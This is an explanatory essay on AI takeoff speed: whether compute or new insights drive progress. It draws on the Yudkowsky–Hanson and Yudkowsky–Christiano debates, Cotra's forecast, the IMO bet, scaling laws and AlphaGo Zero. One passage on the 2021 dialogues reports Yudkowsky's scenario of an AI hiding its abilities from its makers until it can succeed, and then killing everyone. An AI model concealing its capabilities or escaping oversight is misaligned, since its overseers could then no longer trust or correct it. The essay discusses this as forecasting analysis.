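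Yudkowsky wanted a causal model that would fit all the trends, with human brains as one of the causes. *Response to Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), a blog post, objects that while the brains in his argument stayed the same, education, computers and networks improved, so past growth already includes a good deal of reinvestment. This makes it harder to say how much faster growth would become if brains improved too. There is still reason to expect some change, because better tools have never let engineers redesign the minds that use them.

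To make such arguments testable, Yudkowsky proposed three steps:

1. Each side writes its position as a set of growth curves, which relate what goes in (such as computing power or research time) to what comes out. It also states which curves it thinks past data rule out, and why.
2. Researchers combine the positions in one framework, so that readers can see which assumptions lead to which outcomes.
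3. Researchers assign probabilities to the curves, giving more to simple ones, update them on the historical evidence, and read off a forecast.

Under this scheme, Yudkowsky would have to say which curve the 3.2 and 1.8 million years exclude, and Hanson would have to say which curves his series of growth rates excludes. Yudkowsky did not do this. He never estimated *k*, and he guessed that early attempts to model an explosion would probably give the answer "Dunno". He was still confident that history excludes most simple curves that do not lead to an explosion, but this is hard to check without a list of the curves.

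Even then, a single *k* might not be enough, because returns probably differ between levels of ability and between tasks, as the contrast between mathematics and astronomy suggests. An AI might improve quickly up to the level of a good programmer and slowly after that, or the other way round. Yudkowsky thought that a self-improving AI would either stall or break through, with only a narrow range of cases in between, because any steady improvement would lead to faster growth. But if returns fall at some higher level of ability, an AI could break through one range and stall in the next.

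### Bostrom's recalcitrance

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom put the question more simply. The rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals the optimisation power, or effort that people and machines apply to improving it, divided by its recalcitrance, or the effort each further unit of intelligence takes. Human researchers supply the optimisation power at first, but the system supplies more and more of it as it improves.

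Ben Hoffman works through the mathematics in *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*. Once the system does nearly all the work, d*I*/d*t* = *A*·*I*/*R*, where *I* is the system's intelligence, *R* its recalcitrance and *A* a constant. The table assumes that the first doubling of intelligence takes a year.

| Recalcitrance | Equation | Growth | First three doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
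| Rises with intelligence (*R* = *I*) | d*I*/d*t* = *A* | Linear | 1, 2 and 4 years |
| Stays constant (*R* = 1) | d*I*/d*t* = *A*·*I* | Exponential | 1, 1 and 1 year |
| Falls as intelligence rises (*R* = 1/*I*) | d*I*/d*t* = *A*·*I*² | Infinite after 2 years | 12, 6 and 3 months |

The last row has the same equation as Yudkowsky's scenario of chip researchers who run on the chips they design. Bostrom mentions Moore's law as a possible example of falling recalcitrance, but Bloom and colleagues found that each doubling has on average taken more research than the one before. Even the first row gives faster growth than Yudkowsky's fizzle scenario, in which the effort needed for each step grows exponentially, so intelligence grows only about as fast as the logarithm of time.

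Bostrom's version separates effort from difficulty, which *k* combines in one number. A project could speed up because it gains a million new researchers or because the problem gets easier. Recalcitrance, his term for difficulty, can also differ between hardware and software. Bostrom imagined an AI that lacks one insight and might jump from below human level to far above it once somebody finds that insight. In his terms, the insight-limited view is that recalcitrance is very high until the discovery and very low just after it. But he had no more data than Yudkowsky for calculating recalcitrance.

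Hoffman extended the model to an AI that can either improve its own software or earn money to buy hardware. If *S* is software, *H* is hardware, and intelligence is *S*^α·*H*^β, the AI grows fastest when it devotes α/(α + β) of its effort to software, whatever hardware costs. With α = β = 0.6, it should split its effort equally, and growth accelerates without limit because the exponents add up to 1.2, which is more than 1.

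If the same AI cannot buy more hardware, only the 0.6 for software remains, and its percentage growth rate falls steadily. The same algorithms can therefore lead to an explosion or a slowdown, depending on whether the AI can buy more chips. An AI can accelerate without limit on fixed hardware only if α is greater than 1, and neither Yudkowsky nor Bostrom estimated α.

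## What did the 2021 dialogues on takeoff say about compute and insight?

Christiano's way of forecasting takeoff does not require an estimate of α. He argued in "Takeoff Speeds" that, whatever the returns on software and hardware turn out to be, somebody will build a slightly worse AI before anybody builds an incredibly powerful one, and the slightly worse AI will already be changing the world. He made this claim testable by predicting that the world economy will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, roughly six times the present rate.

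In the first dialogue, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky made the opposite forecast and expected growth to stay near 5% a year until an AI kills everyone. He thought regulators would keep most useful AI out of the economy until then, and that an AI planning something its makers would dislike would hide its abilities until it was sure of succeeding. So the economy could look normal even if the AI itself had been improving smoothly. But Yudkowsky also doubted that the improvement would be smooth, and most of what the dialogues contain about compute and insight comes from that disagreement.

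### A slightly worse version comes first

Christiano's argument relies on competition. He said he would be surprised if research produced something worth far more than the money spent on it. A field that few people have worked on may still offer large gains for little money. Once many well-funded teams have searched it, only modest improvements remain, and the leading team is a little ahead of the next.

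Yudkowsky and Christiano used Go as a test case. Yudkowsky regarded AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best players in 2016 and 2017, as a break in the trend. Christiano replied that individual programmers had written the strongest earlier programs, so the jump came from a large laboratory taking over from them, and even then it took a few years. When Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky returned to the subject on 20 September, Christiano asked whether Yudkowsky thought neural networks had made a noticeable jump in the quality of chess programs, which people had worked on for much longer.

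On this account, human-level AI cannot arrive the way AlphaGo did, because by then everyone will already be spending as much as they can afford. Christiano guessed that the world spent about $10 billion on AI research and $100 billion on hardware research in 2021. He expected the total to reach trillions, with AI companies bidding up the price of everything that goes into making chips.

In this picture, compute makes progress predictable because models improve steadily as developers scale them up. An early version is nearly useless, and each doubling of scale or year of research makes it somewhat better. A new ability usually takes a lot of compute at first and less as methods improve, so Christiano also proposed measuring progress by how fast that requirement falls. Yudkowsky thought this would be "a cool thing to measure" but not obviously relevant to anything important.

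Christiano expected AI to take over AI research in the same gradual way. He thought AI tools would at some point make the whole field, people and machines together, twice as productive. The next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. If the first doubling takes a year, the total time, 12 + 6 + 3 + … months, never exceeds 24 months. This is the same kind of runaway growth as in Yudkowsky's scenario of chip researchers who run on their own chips. So Christiano's "slow" takeoff is slow only by comparison. He thought AI would overtake human researchers when it was about as fast as they were, and he saw no reason why this would happen only once AI could double its ability in ten seconds.

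### Nineteen insights out of twenty

Yudkowsky accepted that every invention has a forerunner, but denied that the forerunner has to be nearly as useful. An hour before Fermi's reactor went critical, a pile of uranium and graphite was almost critical. The Wright brothers built prototypes, but none flew 80% slower than their working aeroplane. An AI built on 19 of the 20 critical insights need not have 95% of the final system's intelligence, and it might have none of that system's effect on the world. He asked which cryptocurrency had 95% of Bitcoin's ideas a year earlier and handled a tenth as many transactions.

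He compared the missing idea to batch normalisation, a technique that stabilises the training of neural networks. A project might achieve nothing until somebody tells its engineers about such a trick, and then suddenly work. Christiano agreed that this happens to individual projects all the time, but he did not think it happens to the best systems in a field, because their builders have already found the tricks that give giant gains.

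In Yudkowsky's account, more computing power makes the missing insight more dangerous, because once developers find it, the hardware determines how powerful the resulting system becomes. In one of his scenarios, developers combine abilities that chimpanzees have, such as perception and several kinds of memory, with a capacity for reflection, and get something like a human mind. After that, evolution could not make the brain a hundred times larger all at once, but developers can use a hundred times as many chips. In another scenario, developers see an exciting result and give the system ten times as much computing power.

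The day after the first conversation, Yudkowsky restated the disagreement using the investor Peter Thiel's term "secrets", meaning truths that somebody could discover but few people believe. If Christiano is right, Yudkowsky wrote, nobody can spend $1 billion on compute for the key path to human-level AI before somebody else has spent $100 million on it. The path would already be common knowledge, and several rich companies would be pursuing it. He thought this was true of a few industries, such as chip-making, where many small innovations add up. But the Wright brothers and the builders of the first reactor worked apart from projects with much larger budgets.

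This is the most useful formulation in the dialogues because it shows how compute and insight can both limit progress. A company can buy chips, but someone has to know which program is worth running on them. A company with an unpopular but correct opinion about that could go from a small experiment to an enormous one within months, while the field's total spending showed nothing unusual.

Yudkowsky allowed that human-level AI might come from the methods that companies were already racing to develop. The strongest systems so far have come from those methods. Several rival companies built the language models of 2026, each spending billions of dollars on broadly similar approaches, and none has stayed far ahead for long. This is much closer to Christiano's picture than to the example of the Wright brothers. Byrnes expects a better method to come from outside this mainstream, and the record so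 far does not rule that out.

### Chimpanzees

Humans are Yudkowsky's main example of a small change with an enormous effect. Chimpanzees have most of the same brain machinery but have not got 10% of the way to the Moon. Astral Codex Ten points out that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees, and again from chimpanzees to humans. The first increase brought a modest gain, while the second led to civilisation.

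Christiano answered that evolution did not select chimpanzees for making tools or doing science. When a designer ignores some quality, a small change can improve it enormously, because nobody has made the easy improvements yet. Astral Codex Ten compares this to a company that makes brilliant products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. Its sales rise sharply once it sets one up, but a company that cared about profit would have done so already. AI developers care about usefulness, so Christiano expected them to make such improvements early and in small steps.

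Yudkowsky replied that evolution did not select early humans for building nuclear reactors either. It selected them for things like chipping stone and outwitting each other, and the result was good at nearly everything. He inferred that some small changes to a mind's design bring wide abilities all at once, whether or not anybody is looking for them.

In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, Carl Shulman suggests why evolution had not already made those gains. He argues that intelligence correlates with success at work much more strongly in complex jobs. The correlation may be 0.6 or more for scientists and doctors, 0.4 for jobs of low complexity and 0.2 for repetitive manual work. It would presumably be lower still for an animal without hands, perhaps 0.1 for an elephant or an orca. A better brain therefore brings such an animal little benefit to offset the extra food it needs. If so,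 larger brains could have improved thinking fairly smoothly all along, but only a species with hands and the beginnings of a culture benefited enough from many more neurons to justify the extra food.

That favours Christiano and weakens the argument that a special algorithm must separate humans from other apes. But it explains only why brains stayed small, not why human abilities reach so far beyond anything our ancestors needed, which is the part of the example Yudkowsky cared about. AI developers also don't have to repeat evolution's route, and both men treated one event as evidence about a process that works differently.

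### Smooth curves with sudden effects

By 2021 both sides could look at measurements of language models. Yudkowsky asked whether the transformer, the 2017 network design used in GPT-3, would make the curves of performance against model size jump. Christiano said not really. He thought transformers helped significantly, but not hugely compared with making models bigger and other routine improvements. He admitted that he had only one graph in mind.

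In another exchange that Astral Codex Ten recounts, Matthew Barnett, an AI forecaster, showed that OpenAI's GPT models had mostly continued the existing trend on a standard test of how well a model predicts text. The writer Gwern Branwen answered that a trend continues only because people keep finding new methods. Each method improves quickly, then slows down, and without a successor the trend would flatten. He added that nobody can tell from a particular score on the test which abilities a model will have when it reaches that score.

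Branwen warns against treating a smooth curve as proof that compute drives progress. If a field needs a new insight every few years and reliably gets one, its record will look just like that of a field that progresses through scale. He also argues that steady progress can have uneven effects. Astral Codex Ten imagines an AI whose IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. The year it goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a minor paper. The year it goes from 66 to 200, society is transformed, although the rate of improvement is the same.

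Christiano offered to predict anything Yudkowsky considered important, including the number of jobs AI does and how much people pay for it. Yudkowsky had no measure to propose. This was a weakness in his position, because a theory of sudden change is very hard to test without a quantity in which to look for the change.

Shulman came closest to proposing a test. He said that if Yudkowsky was right, there would be huge kinks in the error curves of AI systems that write programs or solve problems from the Putnam, an American mathematics competition for university students. These kinks would come from a local discovery with a much bigger effect than the transformer, not from a larger budget. Yudkowsky broadly accepted this description. The insight-limited view he defended in 2021 therefore predicts a large gain at constant compute.

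The participants also looked outside AI, at vaccine development. In a survey of past vaccines, development took 29 years on average, and the fastest, for rabies, took four. Several COVID-19 vaccines then went from the virus's genetic sequence to public use in under twelve months. A forecaster who extended the old trend would have been badly wrong, which supports Yudkowsky's view. But governments had spent billions of dollars on the problem at once, and researchers had worked on the main methods for years, so Christiano could treat it as an example of what sudden heavy investment does in a field that already has the ideas.

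### Cotra's forecast and the trick that never works

Ajeya Cotra had published the most detailed compute-based forecast of AI in 2020, as a draft report for Open Philanthropy. She estimated, mainly from biology, how much compute it would take to train an AI that could transform the world with 2020 methods. Her lowest estimate was roughly the computation a human brain does while growing up, about 10^24 FLOP, and her highest was roughly everything that all nervous systems have computed since they first evolved, about 10^41 FLOP. She weighted the estimates and combined them with forecasts of how fast better methods would reduce the requirement, how fast computing would get cheaper and how much companies would spend. This gave a probability for each year, with a median around 2050.

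As a simplified example of the method, suppose the training run needs ten billion times as much compute as GPT-3's, and developers become willing to spend ten thousand times as much money. Cheaper chips and better methods must supply the remaining factor of a million, or about twenty doublings. Cotra assumed that chip prices and the compute a task requires would each halve every two to three years. If both halve every two and a half years, the twenty doublings take 25 years. If better methods instead halve the compute required every eight months, while chip prices fall as before, the doublings take about ten and a half years.

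Yudkowsky attacked the whole approach in his December 2021 essay "Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works". He objected that brains and computers use their resources differently. Nobody, he wrote, concludes that human-level AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with the brain's 20 watts. He thought counting operations instead of watts was no better, for the reason he had given in 2008 against Moravec's forecasts. Moravec had used a similar method in the 1980s and arrived at 2010. Yudkowsky also noted that forecasters tend to place human-level AI about thirty years ahead, and that 2050 was thirty years from 2020.

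Yudkowsky's strongest objection was to Cotra's starting point. She estimated how much compute human-level AI would need with 2020 methods, while he expected it to use methods that nobody had yet invented. Cotra allowed for improvement at a steady rate, but Yudkowsky thought the important changes would be entirely new methods, which can cut the compute needed by a huge factor at a time that trends can't predict.

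Holden Karnofsky, whose organisation had produced the report, replied that month. He treated the estimate as a loose upper bound, because if the methods of 2020 and enough compute would suffice by mid-century, new ideas could only bring the date forward. This is a sound use of the estimate and is compatible with the insight-limited view. But many readers had taken 2050 as the most likely date, not as an upper bound.

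Shulman defended the emphasis on compute differently. He argued that AI progress depends on computing power, human research and time, so a good forecast should include all three. He thought compute deserved the most attention because it has grown by many orders of magnitude, while human labour on AI has grown by only a few. A critic did not see why this meant forecasters could ignore labour.

The critic was right to be wary, because an input that has hardly changed cannot explain much of the past change but may still matter a great deal if it starts to grow. In chip research, for example, Bloom and colleagues found an 18-fold rise in the researchers needed to sustain Moore's law. That is only about four doublings, against about twenty doublings of the transistors on a chip. If labour alone explained the growth, each doubling of the workforce would have produced about five doublings of the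 transistors. The true figure is surely lower, because money, tools and time contributed too. Shulman's rule is a good one for the years in which people do the research, but if AI systems multiply the research workforce a thousandfold, a forecast that gives labour a small role because it used to grow slowly will miss the effect.

Cotra's method has held up better than her date. In 2022 she moved her median earlier, to 2040. A reader commenting on a later Astral Codex Ten article about her forecast concluded that "mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project". The rate at which methods improve is that kind of parameter, as the gap between 25 years and ten and a half shows. Yudkowsky had identified the right weakness, although he had in mind a sudden change rather than a steady rate faster than Cotra assumed.

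### Looking for something to bet on

Christiano repeatedly asked Yudkowsky to name a prediction on which they differed. Finding one was difficult because both expected the next few years to follow existing trends. Astral Codex Ten described Yudkowsky as expecting steady growth until everybody suddenly dies, which would look the same as continued steady growth until the deaths began.

Some predictions Christiano made in passing can now be checked. He expected the chip designer Nvidia to lose its large markup as Google and others caught up, and offered to bet that its share price would fall behind that of TSMC, which manufactures the chips. Over the next four years, Nvidia's shares rose several times as much as TSMC's. He also guessed that Codex, OpenAI's first programming assistant, would soon earn under $10 million a year and then double its income annually, which would bring it to at most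 about $320 million after five years. By 2026, AI programming tools were earning billions.

Those misses suggest that leads can last and that income can grow faster than he expected, even in the most competitive part of the field. His broader forecast has done better. He expected investment in AI to climb rapidly, and the biggest technology companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres. Yudkowsky had called a world with trillions of dollars in both AI investment and revenue "pretty darn prohibited" by his model. AI revenue is still far below a trillion dollars, and the world economy is growing no faster than before.

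Yudkowsky also conceded some ground in a later conversation with Ngo, where he called GPT-3 "some evidence" for a view close to Christiano's. Readers still moved towards Yudkowsky's view. After the debate, the Metaculus forecast that Christiano's four-year doubling would come first dropped by about 4%, to 69%.

### The Olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky finally found a disagreement about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students with six problems. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave an 8% chance that, for at least one contest from 2022 to 2025, an AI built beforehand would be able to win a gold medal under contest time limits. Yudkowsky put the chance at 16% or more. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, but Yudkowsky gave no figure for this.

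| Event, 2022 to 2025 | Christiano | Yudkowsky | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bronze or silver medal | Perhaps 20% | No figure | Silver standard in 2024, but outside the time limit |
| Gold medal | 8% | At least 16% | Yes, in 2025 |
| Hardest problem | 4% | No figure | No |

In 2024 Google DeepMind's systems solved four of the six International Math Olympiad problems, enough for a silver medal. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, recounts that people first had to translate the problems into a formal mathematical language, and that the systems needed up to three days for some of them. Before the results of the 2025 contest were known, traders on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* at one point gave a 45% chance of gold.

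OpenAI announced its result on 19 July. According to *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025), an experimental language model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Google followed two days later, and the title of another post, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Willison, 2025), indicates that its result was official. Both models solved problems 1 to 5 and failed on problem 6, scoring 35 out of 42.

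The two results met the terms Christiano had written down before the contest for conceding the bet. The AI had to be built before 15 July and finish each day's problems within four and a half hours, and only complete solutions would count. He would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible. A reader of his original post reported that the market had resolved to yes "with Paul confirming".

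They borrowed the idea from the IMO Grand Challenge, a public contest that also required developers to publish the AI openly before the first day. Neither company had done so, but this does not affect who won, because Yudkowsky had said in 2021 that he was forecasting the technical ability and not the publication.

Christiano was right about the hardest problem. His rule was to pick problem 6, unless problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra, in which case he would pick problem 3. That exception applied in 2024, when DeepMind's system solved problem 6 but not problem 3. In 2025 problem 6 was combinatorics, so the rule picked problem 6, the only problem that neither company's model could solve.

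The bet is weak evidence about who forecasts better. Yudkowsky had given an AI gold twice the probability that Christiano had, so he earned one bit of credit, and someone who had trusted the two equally should now favour him by two to one. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have earned only an eighth of a bit, because he had given that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky had given it 84%. Christiano thought that even the two-to-one ratio might be too generous, because neither of them had studied the question carefully. Before the 2025 contest he explained that he had first thought gold was significantly more than five years away, then raised his probability within a week after looking at old problems, but probably not by enough. He called this a classic case of overestimating how difficult tasks in one's own field are for a machine.

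The bet is even weaker evidence about hardware and insight. Christiano wrote in 2022 that it had little bearing on whether trends continue, because there was no trend in AI performance on Olympiad mathematics to extend. He thought it also had little bearing on whether crowded fields progress smoothly, because few people had invested in automated proof. He also thought that he and Yudkowsky were hopeful about similar methods. But he said that a gold medal would raise his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 50%, because it would suggest that social obstacles and engineering effort limit the pace more than the steady scaling of models does.

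Both companies' gold medals were partly due to luck in the choice of problems. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, while the sixth was far beyond anything they had solved. If one of the five had been slightly harder, the same models might have missed gold, since their scores were only just high enough.

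OpenAI credited its result to new methods in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, and to letting the model use more computing power while working on a problem. The insight and the extra hardware arrived together, so the medal doesn't show how much each contributed. DeepMind's silver in 2024 looks like Christiano's slightly worse version arriving a year earlier, but it came from specialised systems working in a formal language, while the gold medals came from general language models writing ordinary prose, so the timing doesn't settle the question either. Shulman's test would require scores for the old and new methods at the same amount of compute, and neither company published that comparison.

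## Do the bitter lesson and scaling laws show that compute sets the pace?

The Olympiad medals came from a single contest, but people who think compute sets the pace of AI progress usually rely on two much longer records. One is the history of which research methods have prevailed since the 1950s, summed up in a short essay by Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. The other is a series of measurements of how much language models improve when developers train them with more compute.

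### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) claimed that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective", by a large margin. He attributed this to the falling price of computation. On a machine of fixed speed, the easiest way to improve a program is to build in what people know about the task. But far more compute becomes available in little more time than a typical research project takes, and programs built this way often cannot use it well. Search (trying many possibilities) and learning (adjusting a program to fit data) can use as much compute as is available.

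Sutton saw the same sequence again and again. Building in knowledge helps at first, then the gains level off, and eventually a breakthrough comes from scaling up search and learning. He gave four cases:

- In chess, most researchers tried to capture how people understand the game. Deep Blue beat Kasparov with massive search on special hardware.
- Go researchers spent decades using human knowledge to avoid search. About twenty years after Deep Blue, programs that combined search with learning from games against themselves overtook everything else.
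- In the 1970s the US defence agency DARPA sponsored a contest in speech recognition. Programs with built-in knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract lost to statistical models that did much more calculation.
- Early vision programs looked for edges and other features that people had designed. Modern neural networks keep only a few such assumptions, for example that an object can appear anywhere in a picture.

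Sutton chose these cases after the contests were over, so they cannot show how often built-in knowledge wins. They support the claim that the best results require a lot of compute. People also quote the essay as if compute were sufficient, and today's methods would reach human-level ability if somebody bought enough chips. The four cases count against that, because each one required a new method to replace an old one. A further claim is that an ability arrives roughly when the compute for it becomes affordable. This fits chess and Go fairly well, since search was already an old idea by the time it succeeded.

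### Brooks's reply

A week later the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in *A Better Lesson* that human ingenuity had only moved to a different part of the work. Image-labelling networks work because engineers designed them to recognise an object wherever it appears. He thought training would take many orders of magnitude more computation if a network had to learn that for itself. People also choose each network's architecture and training procedure and prepare its data. Brooks also described a driving system that mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People don't make that mistake, because stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white. He wanted comparisons to count the total cost of a solution, including human effort and electricity.

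Google researchers tested part of this in 2020 with a network that lacked most of the usual built-in assumptions about pictures. It did worse than good conventional networks when trained on about a million images, but better when trained on 300 million. The result supports both Sutton's claim that the more general method does better given enough data and Brooks's point that it is expensive.

Brooks also objected that Moore's law was slowing down, but that turned out to matter less than he expected. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* estimates that the compute in prominent training runs doubled about every two years until 2012 and every 3.4 months after that. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep learning boom in 2012, trained for less than a week on two gaming cards. Five years later, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero used 300,000 times as much compute. At the old rate, the increase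 would have been about sixfold. Better chips account for some of the difference, but most of it came from researchers who found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them.

The growth in compute was partly a product of ideas, which complicates the claim that compute sets the timing. Researchers first had to work out how to split training across many chips, and companies bought the chips because earlier results looked promising. The growth was also uneven, since by one later count GPT-3 took only about 1.5 times as much compute in 2020 as AlphaGo Zero had in 2017.

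OpenAI also lists important results that needed little compute. One is the transformer, which took about fifteen times as much compute to train as AlexNet. AlexNet's two gaming cards could therefore have trained it in about twelve weeks, if the model had fitted in their memory, five years before anyone published the design. But those twelve weeks cover only the successful attempt, and a researcher who could try only four designs a year would probably not have found it. Cheap compute can lead to an idea sooner even when the idea needs very little, which was Moravec's point about the 1980s computers he compared to insect brains.

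### What ten times the compute buys

A language model learns to predict the next token in a text. Its loss measures how little probability it gave to the tokens that actually came next. If it gives the right token a probability of one in eight, the loss is 3 bits. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI found that, as long as developers balance model size and data well, the loss follows a power law in compute:

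L = k · C^(−0.05)

Here *C* is the training compute and *k* is a constant. Using ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, an 11% cut. Halving the loss takes about a million (2^20) times as much compute. The law was useful because a developer could train several small models, draw a line through their results, and predict how well a much larger one would do before paying to train it.

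Training takes about 6·*N*·*D* operations, where *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and *D* is the number of tokens of text. A developer with a fixed amount of compute therefore has to choose between a larger model and more text. Under the 2020 recipe, a developer with ten times the compute would train a model 5.4 times as large on only 1.9 times as much text.

In 2022 researchers at DeepMind adjusted the training schedule to the length of each run, which the earlier experiments had not done, and got a different answer. Both quantities should grow equally, by a factor of 3.2 for ten times the compute, with about 20 tokens for every parameter. Their formula also has a floor:

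L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

The 1.69 is the loss that remains however large the model is, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Losses in this formula are in units of about 1.44 bits. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens, for which the formula gives a loss of 2.00. A model with 32 billion parameters and 640 billion tokens gets the same loss with 39% of the compute, so the better recipe cut the compute needed by a factor of about two and a half. It was the kind of modest insight that Hanson expects, and rivals could use it too because DeepMind published it.

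Developers have since moved on from that recipe as well. Smaller models cost less to run, so companies often train them on far more text than the recipe recommends. Meta trained its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on about 1,900 tokens per parameter.

*>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), from Magic, a company that builds AI for programming, gives more recent figures. It reports the loss, in bits per byte, of Magic's own models on text excluded from their training.

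| Training compute (FLOP, roughly) | Private code | Research papers | Mathematical reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 0.246 | 0.527 | 0.890 |
| 10^22 | 0.222 | 0.463 | 0.770 |
| 10^23 | 0.202 | 0.407 | 0.647 |
| 10^24 | 0.194 | 0.383 | 0.587 |

On code, each of the first two steps cut the loss by 9 or 10%, and the third cut it by 4%. The other two columns also show a smaller gain at the last step, as expected if the loss is approaching a floor.

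Magic says that its recipe matches DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading openly available model, with about a fiftieth of the compute, or around half of what GPT-3 used. Magic made these measurements itself and benefits from the claim, so the factor of fifty may well be too high. But even a factor of ten would mean that compute alone is a poor guide to a model's quality. A scaling law describes the effect of adding compute while the method stays the same, so it can't show that the method is unimportant.

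### What AlphaGo Zero showed

DeepMind gave AlphaGo Zero the rules of Go and no human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe how it taught itself:

1. A neural network takes a board position and produces *p*, a probability for each possible move, and *v*, an estimate of who will win.
2. A search uses the network to explore 1,600 continuations and produces better move probabilities, *π*.
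3. The program plays a whole game against itself, choosing moves according to *π*. The result, *z*, is +1 or −1.
4. Training moves *p* towards *π* and *v* towards *z*, and the cycle starts again with a stronger network.

The fourth step minimises

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

where *θ* stands for the network's parameters and the last term keeps them from growing too large. After three days, starting from random moves, the program beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0.

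In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence against Hanson. The program had improved after DeepMind threw out centuries of Go knowledge. Its design was simpler than its predecessor's and did not depend on parts from many other companies. In about two years, Go programs had gone from losing to professionals to being far out of their reach, without the self-improvement that most of his 2008 argument had been about. He said he would have lost money betting against that speed.

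Hanson replied that computer science already has many simple tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data, and that DeepMind had found another. He doubted that a few such tools could do everything in the world economy. He saw one more tool as little evidence on this question, just as a big terrorist attack is little evidence that attacks are becoming more common, because the days without attacks count too. In *How Different AGI Software* he had already used his 2008 view of innovation to answer an earlier claim about Go programs. He thought the complexity of strong and broad systems would be better evidence.

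Large language models are now the broadest such systems. Their core designs fit in a few hundred lines of code, but the data, training tasks and infrastructure around them require thousands of people, so each side has some evidence. Yudkowsky later wrote that he had been surprised by how little architectural complexity general systems needed and how fast they improved with more compute. He said this made it more plausible that AI could stay for a while at interesting but not superintelligent levels, which brings him closer to Christiano's view.

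Others pointed to the hardware, as Miles Brundage had with the first AlphaGo. He wrote in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016) that AlphaGo's largest version ran on 280 graphics chips and 1,920 ordinary processors, much more than any earlier Go program had used, so it was unclear how much of its lead would remain on equal hardware.

AlphaGo Zero played its matches on four of Google's specialised chips, called TPUs, but its three days of training used far more. Yudkowsky's 2017 post begins by citing the four TPUs and the three days together. *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* (2018), an outsider's estimate, calculates the training compute from 4.9 million games of about 211 moves, with 0.4 seconds of computing per move. That makes 4.1 × 10^8 seconds, or about thirteen years on a single four-TPU machine. To finish in three days, or 259,200 seconds, DeepMind must have used about 1,600 such machines.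 Renting the chips would have cost about $3 million, and about $35 million for a longer forty-day run.

Silver and colleagues came closest to separating design from compute. They trained four networks on the same set of games, so only the design differed. Switching to a residual network, a design that makes very deep networks easier to train, added more than 600 points to the program's rating. Merging two networks into one added about 600 more, partly because the merged network was more efficient. The insight-limited view predicts gains like these. However, Microsoft researchers working on image recognition had developed the residual network, so DeepMind was drawing on a shared stock of ideas, as Hanson would expect.

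Discarding human knowledge contributed less to AlphaGo Zero's strength than the 100–0 result suggests. AlphaGo Master, which had the same algorithm and architecture but also used human games and features, was rated 4,858, against 5,185 for the forty-day version of AlphaGo Zero. The program that beat Lee Sedol was rated 3,739, so most of the gap between it and AlphaGo Zero came from the algorithm, the architecture and the training.

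Sutton told Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton* (2025), that AlphaGo was in a sense a scaled-up version of TD-Gammon, Gerry Tesauro's backgammon program of the early 1990s, with an added innovation in the search. On this account, the main idea existed about 25 years before the hardware it needed, which supports the claim that compute sets the timing. But a 1992 network running on 2017 hardware would have been a much weaker program. Efficiency also kept improving. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* estimates that AlphaZero, DeepMind's next program, reached the same level a year later with an eighth of the compute.

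### A better model from a smaller training run

Language models provided a cleaner test in 2025. Developers first pretrain a model to predict a huge amount of text, then shape it further in post-training, often by rewarding good answers. OpenAI used about ten times as much compute to pretrain GPT-4.5 as it had used for GPT-4, and the result disappointed many people.

The scaling laws still held, though. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the blogger tmychow used the eight text-only Llama 3 models that Meta released in 2024 to estimate how much ten times the compute should improve a model, and found that GPT-4.5 did as well as the trend predicted or better. But a smaller rival did better at valuable work. In *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI told the newsletter Transformer that he believed OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at programming than Anthropic's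 Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

If GPT-5 had followed the pattern of earlier versions, it would have taken about 10^27 FLOP to pretrain, roughly fifty times as much as GPT-4. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 probably took less than GPT-4.5, yet outperformed it on many useful tasks.

The difference came from reasoning models, which appeared in September 2024. Developers train them by reinforcement learning to work through a problem in many steps before answering. Until then, pretraining had taken about a hundred times as much compute as post-training for most models. In Epoch AI's rough illustration, a developer that once spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could get the same performance from $20 million and $2 million, about a ninth of the total.

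This is strong evidence against the simple claim that the size of the training run determines how good the model is. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its compute. Over that time the largest runs grew about fivefold a year, more than fiftyfold in total, but the biggest models were not clearly the best. A new method brought a large gain without more compute, as Yudkowsky's side had predicted. The method did not stay secret, and rivals had their own reasoning models within months.

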